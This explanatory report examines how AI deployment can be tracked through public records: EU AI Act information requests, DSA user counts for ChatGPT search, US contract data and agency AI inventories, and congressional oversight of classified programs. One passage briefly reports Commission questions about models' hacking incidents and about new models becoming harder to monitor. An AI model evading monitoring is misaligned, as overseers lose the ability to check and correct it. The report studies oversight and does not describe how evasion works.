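Developers had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. Compliance was patchy in between. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, March 2026) reported an official's remark that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, even the mandatory summary of training data, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming.

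The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, made little difference to these duties. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software, and the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* finds the Act's core requirements unchanged. The law firm Wilson Sonsini concludes that it did not change when enforcement starts for general-purpose models. The Commission's online edition of the Act labels amended passages but has no such labels in Article 52.

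Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) mentions stronger enforcement tools. One seems to be Article 75a, which was not in the original Act. According to Mondaq, it lets the AI Office inspect premises and interview people about AI systems under its supervision, including systems that a developer builds on its own model. ChatGPT would be an example. It is unclear how much an inspector investigating ChatGPT could ask about an unreleased model on the same premises.

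The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that August, probably on 24 August, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August.

It is also unclear how binding the requests were. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Companies can decline to answer a simple request when it concerns AI systems. Mondaq, however, treats Article 91 requests to model developers as binding, with fines for developers who ignore them.

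One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The other concerned copyright and training data, and Mondaq reports that it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks. Borak applies that figure to the requests as a whole. If Mondaq is right, more than 30 companies had not published this summary, the one document that the Act makes public, a year after the duty began. Some may have been relying on the extra time allowed for older models.

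The Commission did not name the recipients. By October it was reviewing replies, including some from Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Even officials therefore can't treat the replies as a survey of the industry, since they may omit developers that had already told the Commission a great deal.

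In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their models' hacking incidents. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions would be useful for a tracker and worth asking every large developer each year.

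### Dialogue or routine reporting

According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office first holds technical discussions with developers about compliance, and uses its formal powers when those discussions are insufficient. A Commission official described this approach to Soares as "constructive dialogue".

There are sensible reasons for this approach. The technology changes quickly, and an engineer can explain in an hour what a form would leave out. Limiting requests to what is necessary also keeps sensitive details out of government files, although officials must protect whatever they receive. Dialogue has also produced information. In a report from the end of July carried by Euronext, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their hacking incidents before the public knew.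 Companies might be less open if they expected every call to lead to a formal proceeding.

However, informal talks depend on each company's willingness to cooperate. Before the powers took effect, The Decoder reported that talks with OpenAI about giving EU bodies access were already under way, but that cooperation with Anthropic was more difficult. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and call for the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results.

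Routine reporting could supplement the discussions. Developers already have to keep the figures for compute, training time and energy, so sending them to the AI Office once a year would take a few hours and require no new measurements. The proportionality argument is much weaker against half a dozen numbers than against a long questionnaire. The discussions could then focus on what can't be reported as numbers, such as why a developer considers a model safe enough to use internally.

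Uuk reports that the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum in November on capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research and development. Annual figures from developers would give such briefings a firmer basis, and the Office could publish the totals.

This would be easiest to add to the Code. The Commission has said it will consider updates at least every two years, which points to July 2027, and an update would not need a vote in the European Parliament. But signatories would have to agree to it, and Meta would remain outside unless it signed. Covering every developer would probably require amending the Act, and President Trump is already accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies through its digital rules.

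## Counting users of AI assistants under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a different EU law, was adopted in 2022 to regulate services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. It requires them to publish how many people in the EU use them. OpenAI has published this figure for ChatGPT's search feature starting with the six months to October 2024, so a short official series on the use of an AI assistant is now public.

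### The duty and the threshold

Under Article 24(2), every online platform and search engine must publish its average number of monthly active recipients in the EU at least once every six months. The average covers the previous six months, so it understates the current use of a growing service. A service that grows steadily from 100 million recipients in the first month to 150 million in the sixth will report 125 million.

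When the figure reaches 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population, the Commission designates the service as a very large online platform or a very large online search engine, which brings further duties. Some smaller services publish no number. Pexels, a stock photo site, says only that it had fewer than 45 million monthly users in the first half of 2026. If an AI assistant did the same, the public could not use these disclosures to track its growth until it crossed the threshold.

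Companies must publish the figure on their website but need not send it to officials unless asked, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023). They may also replace the old figure with the new one. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* took OpenAI's first figure from an archived screenshot, so anyone building a dataset should save each version of the page.

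### Who counts as an active recipient

A person counts as a recipient of a platform if they see content that the service hosts. To count as a recipient of a search engine, they must submit a query and then see indexed information on the engine's own interface. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a birthday poem is therefore not a recipient of its search feature, while someone who asks about tomorrow's train strike probably is. But ChatGPT often determines automatically whether to search the web. If OpenAI adjusted its models to search more often, the count would rise even if the same people asked the same questions.

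Logged-out use is a bigger problem. People who use a service without an account also count as users, and the company should count each person only once, whatever device they use. But according to the Commission's guidance, the DSA gives companies no right to track people to avoid counting them twice. The company may well count someone twice if they use ChatGPT with an account at work and without one at home.

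LinkedIn publishes two numbers, 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out visits. The number of people could be anywhere from 45.2 million, if all the logged-out visitors also log in at other times, to 177.7 million, if each logged-out visit came from a different person who never logs in. OpenAI's page gives one figure and does not explain the method.

Use through other companies' products is also hard to classify. The DSA excludes incidental use, such as seeing a platform's content through a search engine. When Apple's Siri passes an iPhone owner's question to ChatGPT, the owner has submitted a query but sees the answer on Apple's interface, so it's unclear whether OpenAI should count that person. People who use Microsoft's Copilot, which runs partly on OpenAI's models, presumably count as Microsoft's users, if they count at all.

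Automated agents fit the definition worst. Companies may leave out bots and scrapers if they can identify them, but an agent that runs 500 searches for its owner is acting for one real person, who may never see the results. The guidance dates from early 2023 and doesn't deal with this case.

The EU's General Court settled some of these questions in September 2025, when it rejected a challenge from the fashion retailer Zalando and held that platforms can't leave out people who have not registered, according to Garot's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*. Facebook had counted only registered, logged-in users in 2023, according to Access Now's *Mapping of Very Large Online Platforms (VLOPs)* (2023). The court also accepted that the broad definition may lead companies to overcount. Overcounting does little harm if officials only need to know whether a service has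 passed 45 million users, but it matters for a time series.

In two related cases brought by Meta and TikTok, the court told the Commission to set a single counting method within a year. The Commission appealed. Garot, writing before ChatGPT's designation, found that the Commission had not yet adopted a method.

### What OpenAI has reported

*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites 120.4 million recipients for the six months to September 2025. Two newer figures have followed, the latest on OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

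| Six months ending | Average monthly recipients of ChatGPT search in the EU | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

The count nearly tripled in the half-year to September 2025, then grew by 32 percent and then 17 percent. Part of the early jump came from OpenAI offering search to more people. It launched search for paying customers at the end of October 2024, extended it to all registered users that December, and dropped the need for an account in February 2025. The number of users is limited by the population, but each person can keep using ChatGPT more, so the recent slowdown doesn't mean that use is levelling off.

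It is tempting to divide these figures by OpenAI's worldwide count. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and 120.4 million is 15 percent of that. But the EU figure covers people who used search in a month, averaged over half a year, while Altman's covers everyone who used ChatGPT in a recent week. Here are two invented cases, both of which fit the published figures:

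| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the EU who use ChatGPT in a month | 200 million | 130 million |
| Those who use its search feature | 120 million | 120 million |
| People in the EU who use ChatGPT in a week | 160 million | 80 million |
| EU share of 800 million weekly users | 20% | 10% |

The EU's true share is not 15 percent in either case, and it could be twice as large in one as in the other. OpenAI warns against relying on the EU figure for other purposes. The warning is sound here, although companies have an obvious interest in giving it.

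### What kind of service a chatbot is

The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the law has no category for chatbots. How a chatbot is classified matters to anyone tracking its use, because only online platforms and search engines have to publish user counts.

The case for calling ChatGPT a search engine rests on Article 3(j), which covers services that let users search "in principle, all websites" and return results in any format, as ChatGPT does when it searches the web. A recital in the AI Act's explanatory preamble also says that a chatbot can be used to provide a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that the law requires this functional reading. Mondaq's *EU Commission Classifies ChatGPT As A Search Engine* notes the objection that ChatGPT keeps no web index of its own, but concludes that the definition applies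 anyway. That seems right, because ChatGPT draws on outside search providers and users have no reason to care who owns the index.

Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it answers from its training alone, because the model has stored much of what was on the web. This is unconvincing, because they concede that such knowledge can no longer be traced to particular sources, and their reasoning would also make a model running on a laptop with no internet connection a search engine.

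An online platform stores information that users provide and disseminates it to the public. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations are private, so they don't fit this definition. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up and can share with others, fit much better, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use them. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out another difficulty. Platforms have a safe harbour, meaning that they are generally not liable for what users upload, and calling ChatGPT a platform might imply that its answers are somebody else's content, even though OpenAI's model writes them.

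ChatGPT could also be a hosting service, the wider category that includes platforms, because it stores users' prompts and files. If it were only a hosting service, OpenAI would not have to publish a user count and the Commission could not designate ChatGPT. Lorente and Gardhouse avoid this result by treating search engines as a kind of hosting service and ChatGPT as a mixture of search engine and platform.

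The Commission chose a narrower mixed classification, calling ChatGPT "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" in a statement quoted by Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. It is unclear how much ordinary chat this covers, and the Commission has not yet published the decision. Stan, drawing on Politico's reporting, gives the example that asking for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

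*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests a way around this, because OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and the chat function may be one. The Commission also has a practical argument for that reading, since it could hardly judge how ChatGPT summarises election news without examining the model that writes the summaries.

### Which assistants the Commission has designated

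On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large service under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the first AI chatbot to be designated. The Commission's list of such services, updated on 6 November, shows how unevenly the DSA covers AI assistants.

| Service | Status | Reported monthly recipients | What the figure says about AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Very large search engine | 159.1 million (185.6 million on OpenAI's page) | Users of the search feature |
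| Google Search | Very large search engine | 364 million | Doesn't separate readers of AI summaries |
| Bing | Very large search engine | 119 million | Same |
| X, which includes the assistant Grok | Very large platform | 115.1 million | Doesn't separate Grok's users |
| Gemini, Claude and Copilot | No entry of their own | None on the list | Nothing |

An assistant inside a larger service has no separate user count. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is. The Commission can still investigate such an assistant, and it opened a case on Grok in January 2026, but the public doesn't learn how many people use the assistant.

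The missing entries don't prove that Gemini, Claude and Copilot have fewer than 45 million users in the EU. Their owners may not accept that the assistants are search engines, or the Commission may not have decided. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* expects the ChatGPT decision to matter for any assistant that searches the live web. The providers' DSA pages are therefore worth checking every six months.

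### What designation adds

ChatGPT has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*; PPC Land (2026) puts the deadline at the end of December. OpenAI will have to:

- assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to minors or to elections, every year and before launching features likely to affect those risks critically;
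- pay for an independent audit every year;
- publish transparency reports twice a year on the Commission's standard templates;
- keep a public archive of advertisements, which ChatGPT began showing in Europe in August;
- give researchers access to data.

The transparency reports should be the first source to improve the data on user numbers over time, because a very large service must break its count down by member state. Google already does this for Search, YouTube and three other services. If ChatGPT's count were broken down the same way, anyone tracking its use could compare each country's count with its population and see where the assistant has spread fastest.

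Risk assessments take much longer to reach the public, because companies may wait until the audit is done. The first very large services, designated in April 2023, published theirs in November 2024. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's assessment would appear around spring 2028, with confidential parts removed.

The audit should also cover the user count, because auditors examine compliance with the counting duty. The Commission can also check the count independently. It estimated the users of very large services with data from two market research firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, to calculate the yearly fee those services pay towards their supervision (General Court, 2025, in the TikTok case). Such estimates could reveal a badly wrong figure, but they would be less useful for distinguishing ChatGPT's search users from its other users.

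Researchers with official approval can request internal data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, which is using this route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. But PPC Land reports that the German regulator had received only eight applications by the end of 2025 and that researchers withdrew six of them. Researchers without approval may collect only data that is publicly accessible on the service, which is useful for studying posts on X but much less useful for studying private conversations with a chatbot.

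### Reach is not dependence

The DSA mainly concerns what people see online, and a count of users suits that purpose well because it is good evidence of reach. If 185.6 million people in the EU really use ChatGPT search each month, a change in how it chooses its sources could affect about two in five residents.

The user count is much weaker evidence of dependence. Someone who looked up one recipe in a month counts the same as a translator who uses ChatGPT all day. Many people in the count must also use Google Search, and could switch back to it within minutes if ChatGPT went offline. Because users overlap, adding up the counts for Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT would not give the number of people who search the web.

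User counts mostly leave out business and government use or make it impossible to identify. They include a civil servant who uses ChatGPT search at work, but don't distinguish that person from a teenager doing homework. If a ministry builds OpenAI's model into its own case-handling software, the counts probably exclude its staff and the citizens whose cases they handle, even though the ministry might find that software far harder to replace than a chatbot.

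User counts also don't measure how much work AI systems do. Suppose 100 million people each ask an assistant ten questions a month and get a billion answers in total. Suppose also that a bank gives agents to 50,000 employees, and each employee's agents complete 1,000 tasks a day for 20 working days. The agents also complete a billion tasks, but the bank's 50,000 users are only about a tenth of one percent of the DSA's threshold. As companies hand more work to agents, user counts will become a worse measure of how much AI systems do.

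The Commission could improve the count by asking for separate figures for search, all chat and use through other companies' products. It could do this in the method the General Court told it to adopt. Measuring the work done would probably need a new duty, because the Act counts recipients rather than tasks.

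## Government contracts and agency use

User counts mostly leave out government use of AI, but the United States publishes two kinds of records on it. A contract database shows what federal agencies have agreed to pay and to whom, and a yearly inventory lists what they use AI for. Neither refers to the other, so it is hard to find out what a particular system costs or whose model it runs on.

### Tracing a purchase

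Agencies must report their contracts to the Federal Procurement Data System, and USAspending.gov, the official spending website, copies from it daily. They reported about $755 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency*, an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. These are the fields to look at in an award record:

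- the contract identifier, which stays the same through every amendment;
- the vendor's legal name and government-issued number;
- the ceiling, which is the most the contract may pay;
- the obligation, which is the money the agency has committed so far;
- a product code, an industry code and a short description.

Each amendment adds a row with its own obligation, which is negative if the agency takes back money it had committed. The sum of those rows is the total committed, not the amount paid, because payment comes later.

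The large agencies certify that the key fields in their contract records are nearly 98 percent accurate, but none of those fields identifies AI. Product codes distinguish software from training or research, and an AI purchase goes under whichever category it most resembles. Researchers therefore search the contract descriptions for words like "AI", which misses contracts that don't mention it. GAO found that vendors sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had not asked for it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) turned to a commercial data firm for help, and its *Tracking Industry in Government Contracts* describes finding all the relevant contracts as challenging.

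Other AI purchases are hard to find even with a good search:

- **Resellers and cloud marketplaces.** The record names the company that the agency pays, which may be a software reseller or a cloud provider, not the model's developer.
- **Bundles.** An assistant may come with an office software subscription or run inside another company's product. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) mentions press reports that the military used Anthropic's Claude through its contract with Palantir, a data analysis company. Contractors must report some subcontracts, but generally not supply agreements that serve several contracts at once, as a model licence often does.
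- **Nominal prices.** In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year of access for $1. Agencies don't normally have to report purchases that small, and a $1 entry would reveal nothing about how many people use the product.
- **Delays.** The public sees defense contracts 90 days late, so in early December it can see those signed up to early September. Classified purchases don't appear at all.

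The military often funds prototypes through other transaction agreements, flexible deals outside most contracting rules. Hart, a witness before the Senate's small business committee, cited a GAO finding that $40 billion of these agreements was missing from USAspending. According to The Lobby News' *Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025*, a law signed on 11 September 2026 gives the government three years to automate the flow of this data to USAspending and requires an annual report on what is still missing. Until the data flows automatically, a tracker who relies on USAspending alone could miss some of the best-known AI deals.

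### The OpenAI award

One of those deals is the Defense Department's agreement with OpenAI, announced in June 2025. HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes contract data, shows the official notice and the award record on its page *HQ08832590012*.

| | Official notice, June 2025 | Award record, last changed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value or ceiling | $200,000,000 | $1,999,999 |
| Committed | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million |
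| End date | July 2026 | 15 June 2027 |
| Place of work | Mainly the Washington area | Las Vegas |
| Industry code | Not given | Not reported |

The department committed about 1 percent of the announced value at signing, and the total had barely changed nine months later. OpenAI called the $200 million a ceiling in its announcement, but GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* put the full amount in its headline without calling it a ceiling. The ceiling field in the contract database started at $1,999,998 and rose by only one dollar. A dataset built from the government's official notices would therefore show a ceiling a hundred times higher than one built from its contract database.

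The military has committed more to OpenAI than the $2 million under the famous award. HigherGov also lists an October 2025 agreement with US Cyber Command for "AI platform training", with the full $3.5 million committed at signing. That is 75 percent more, but it is below the $7.5 million threshold at which the department normally issues notices of awards. The two agreements also have different product codes, one for software services and the other for training, so a search for one code would miss the other agreement.

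A dashboard that records ceilings as spending would show $203.5 million for these two agreements, although only $5.5 million was committed. In July 2025 the same defense office announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Adding those would raise the total to about $800 million without showing how much the department had committed to any of the three companies.

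The gap between contract ceilings and obligations, the money actually committed, is just as large across the government. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) analysed 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 that mention AI in their descriptions. Their ceilings came to $91.8 billion and their obligations to $7.2 billion, less than 8 percent of the ceilings. Compared with the team's previous study, ceilings grew by 1,912 percent and obligations by 966 percent. The paper also reports that the Defense Department accounts for 98.9 percent of federal AI spending, but that figure is based on ceilings, and the department's share of obligations could be quite different.

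Contract ceilings are worth recording because they show how far an agency could expand its purchases without negotiating a new deal. They need their own column, with a date for each ceiling.

### What agencies list in their inventories

The contract database shows what the government buys, while the use-case inventories are meant to show how it uses AI. A 2020 executive order created the inventories, and Congress later required them by law. The current rules come from M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has agencies report each use's purpose, outputs, stage of development, start date and vendor name, among other things, but not its cost, number of users or underlying model.

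Agencies must also state whether a use is high-impact, which broadly means the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. For deployed high-impact uses, they must answer further questions about testing, monitoring and appeals.

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit inventories. Other agencies can leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research, and can withhold entries from the public where the law allows it, though not merely to avoid embarrassment. OMB also lets them report 20 common uses of commercial AI, such as drafting documents and writing code, once for the whole agency, which makes some of the most widespread uses the least visible. A chatbot provided to 10,000 employees may appear as one line in a list, even though a pilot with five users gets a full entry. More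 than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least that many employees a major chatbot, an OMB official said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

OMB's latest combined inventory, published in April 2026, covers 2025 and has 3,611 entries. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) calls this an increase of 105 percent over 2024, while Brookings puts it at 69 percent. Both calculations are right, but they use different 2024 totals, 1,757 entries for Government Executive and about 2,100 for Brookings. The totals probably differ because agencies added to the 2024 inventory after its first release.

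Some of the growth comes from more complete reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and told FedScoop that the increase came from reporting research it had previously left out, not from a major change in use. Without NASA, the increase on Brookings' baseline falls from 69 percent to about 50 percent. Anyone tracking how fast the government is adopting AI should therefore compare the same agencies under the same reporting rules.

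The high-impact label is even harder to compare. Agencies applied it to 445 uses, or 12 percent, and put another 110 in a category for uses that seemed high-impact but that the agencies judged were not. The label depends largely on whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision, and officials can usually say that a person made the final decision. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement used this reasoning to avoid the label, while Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, kept it for uses where AI was not the sole basis for a decision. More than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risks. Several agencies also edited their inventories around a compliance deadline in April, and some removed the label, so it's worth saving every version.

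### What the auditors found

GAO has checked the inventories more than once. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined, and two of them included systems that turned out not to be AI.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looked more closely at one agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In June 2025 the IRS had 126 active AI uses in its internal inventory, 65 of which it did not have to publish because they were sensitive or for research. GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter did not state an expected benefit, and nearly a tenth did not give a status or stage. Some uses were also listed late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a system to identify possible insider threats, but did not list it until June 2025.

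The omissions matter more for tracking vendors. The IRS had left out AI that the company ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities, because IRS officials did not know the service used AI. It had also left out several contracted tools that help build criminal cases. As of May 2025, procurement staff had not checked thousands of contract documents for AI and had no plans to. The IRS agreed with all of GAO's recommendations and has since issued clearer rules, but other agencies may have similar gaps that nobody has audited.

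MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that GAO found no published AI inventory from the Small Business Administration for 2021 to 2024. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency had an internal list in 2024 but did not publish it, citing missing documentation and staff turnover. Its absence from the earlier data therefore did not mean it had no AI to report.

Even complete entries may say little. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the FBI described the output of one tool merely as "text".

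### Matching a use to a contract

A tracker can sometimes match an inventory entry to a contract and a vendor, but only by guesswork. The form in OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) had a field for the contract identifier of systems developed under contract. The 2025 form replaced this field with one for the vendor's name.

According to Brookings, more than half of the inventory's entries give no details of how the agency obtained or developed the system. Of the roughly 1,600 that do, about 63 percent involved contractors. Looking for a contract therefore makes sense for only around 1,000 entries, or 28 percent of the inventory.

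A vendor's name is a weak basis for matching inventory entries to contracts. Claude appears 25 times in the inventory, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. A search of the contract database for "Anthropic" would miss any agency that bought Claude through a reseller or a cloud provider. Microsoft has so many federal contracts that its name alone can't show which one covers a particular Copilot entry.

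An agency's annual AI inventory can show that a use has ended but not when. For example, the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, according to Government Executive, but the inventories would not show when each agency stopped. Some agencies also don't keep the permanent identifiers needed to follow an entry from one year to the next.

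### Public registers in the EU and the UK

The EU AI Act creates a database of high-risk systems, including many used for policing, migration and public benefits. The supplier registers the system, and a public authority that uses it registers its use and links to the supplier's entry. This link solves part of the American problem, because the authority can't misspell or omit the supplier's name. But the EU form has no field for the contract, the price or the underlying general-purpose model, and an office chatbot usually doesn't count as high-risk.

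The entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public part of the database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. An outsider could therefore use the database to study an AI system that assesses benefit claims but not one that assesses asylum claims. The database is of little use so far because the Digital Omnibus moved the rules for these high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into compliance.

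The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard collects more detail about fewer systems. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with people directly, and central government departments have had to use it since 2024. The template has fields for the supplier's name, company registration number and role, the type of procurement, and the name and version of the model. The company number makes it easier to find the supplier's contracts in other public records, though there is no field for the contract that paid for the tool.

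| | US inventories | EU database | UK records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Most civilian uses, with exemptions | High-risk systems | Tools that affect or deal with the public |
| Supplier | Name | Link to the supplier's entry | Name and company number |
| Underlying model | No field | No field | Name and version |
| Contract identifier | Not since the 2024 form | No | No |
| Policing and migration | Public unless withheld | Non-public | Public unless exempt |

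The British scheme has a good template, but departments' compliance has been weak. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025, almost a year after the government made them mandatory.

### Fields that would connect the records

The American records could be linked with only a few more fields, and the 2024 inventory form or the British template already includes versions of some of these fields.

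| Field | Where it belongs | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| AI flag: main purpose, one component, or none known | Contract record | Finding AI purchases without keyword searches |
| Model supplier and model | Both | Seeing Anthropic behind a reseller or Palantir |
| Contract identifier | Inventory | Looking up the vendor, ceiling and obligation |
| Permanent use identifier | Inventory, including OMB's combined version | Following one use from year to year |

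Using the identifier to estimate AI spending would require care. If 20 entries all cite the same $10 million software contract, counting the contract once per entry gives $200 million. If AI is a small part of that contract, even $10 million is far too high an estimate of AI spending. The matched data would show which contract supports which use, but rarely what the AI itself costs. IRS officials told GAO that many AI costs, such as shared computing platforms, can't be traced to a single use.

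OMB objects that reporting every use of commercial AI separately is impracticable because so many products now include some. That is a good reason not to require an entry for every spell-checker, but a much weaker reason not to list the contract and model supplier once for a chatbot that 10,000 people use.

IRS procurement staff pointed out that contracts often specify a result and not the technology that produces it, so the buyer may not know whether AI is involved. Vendors usually do know, and OMB already directs agencies to require them to disclose their use of AI when appropriate. Agencies could enter these disclosures directly in the contract record.

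Staff time is a more serious obstacle. The IRS suspended its quality reviews in 2025 after job cuts and accepted entries with little more than a name, contact and business unit. Its officials preferred a partial entry to none. Adding more fields could make entries even less complete, so the contract identifier would be a sensible first addition, since staff can copy it from a record their agency already has.

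Criminal investigators at the IRS worried that their inventory entries would reveal too much, even to colleagues outside law enforcement. GAO suggested a brief entry in the main inventory and a separate, more detailed one with restricted access. Contract identifiers could be kept in the restricted entry, since they may reveal where investigators use a tool even when its purpose is harmless to publish.

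## Classified programs: reports to legislative overseers

Neither the contract database nor the use-case inventories cover classified programs. Outside the executive branch, the people most likely to know what AI these programs use are some members of Congress, a few of their staff, and the auditors who work for them. They generally can't repeat what they hear. A tracker can still find out what kinds of information they receive, and whether the government could release any of it as totals.

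### Who learns what

The National Security Act of 1947, as amended, requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are about to start. For covert action (secret operations to influence events abroad), the president must approve a written finding and normally report it to both committees before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight": the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

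Special access programs are defense programs so secret that even someone with a top-secret clearance needs separate permission to learn about one. By 1 March each year, the Pentagon must tell the armed services and appropriations committees how much it is requesting for these programs in total, and give each program's description, milestones and cost. It must also notify the committees 30 days before starting a new program. The defense secretary can waive the normal report for an especially sensitive program, and then only the chair and senior minority member of each committee receive the information.

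This report gives each program's costs year after year, so it is probably the closest thing to a time series that Congress gets on classified programs. But the law doesn't require the report to identify which programs use AI, or whose AI they use.

The appropriations committees can cut off funding for secret programs. They set amounts and conditions in a classified annex to the spending bill, and can withhold funds until a report arrives. They lose some of this power when the money comes from outside the regular spending bills. For fiscal year 2027, the administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure through reconciliation, a process that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by simple majority, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is more than six times what agencies had committed under all the AI contracts that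 Denford and colleagues found. The armed services committees, not the appropriators, handle that part of the request, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). House appropriators called the funding strategy "risky and uncoordinated".

Most of these duties produce notice of an activity rather than data on a capability. Suppose an agency begins using a commercial model to sort intercepted messages. The intelligence committees might learn from a notice that the work has started and under what legal authority. They would need data to learn which model it is, how many analysts rely on it, how often it is wrong and what would happen if the supplier withdrew it. With only the notice, they might not find out that a pilot for 20 analysts had grown to serve 5,000.

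### The AI duties that remain

For a while, the executive branch had rules that would have produced such data. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a national security memorandum, which he signed a year later. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* puts its length at nearly 40 pages. Under a companion framework, agencies had to keep an annual inventory of high-impact uses, record any waiver of a required safeguard, and report on both to senior officials. This is close to the information someone tracking AI deployment would want, but the reports went mainly to other parts of the executive branch.

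The memorandum stayed in force more than 16 months longer than the executive order, until President Trump replaced it and its "associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The framework's inventories and waiver records are therefore no longer required. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes the old memorandum as outdated and a burden on the adoption of AI.

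NSPM-11 requires a new governance policy for AI in national security systems, "including implementation and reporting requirements", within 90 days, by 3 September. The policy should match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, and those rules include an inventory. No public version of the policy seems to exist, so it's unclear what agencies must now count or who sees the results.

Congress has set its own requirements in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes them in detail. Several concern Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and has senior officials review such weapons before development and again before use.

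| Source | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 memorandum and framework | Inventories of high-impact uses, waiver records, annual reports | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| NSPM-11 | A new policy with reporting requirements | Due in September; no public text evident |
| Defense act for 2024 | Briefing to Congress within 30 days of a change to Directive 3000.09 | In force |
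| Defense act for 2025 | Annual report to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons approved and deployed, including under waivers | In force to the end of 2029 |
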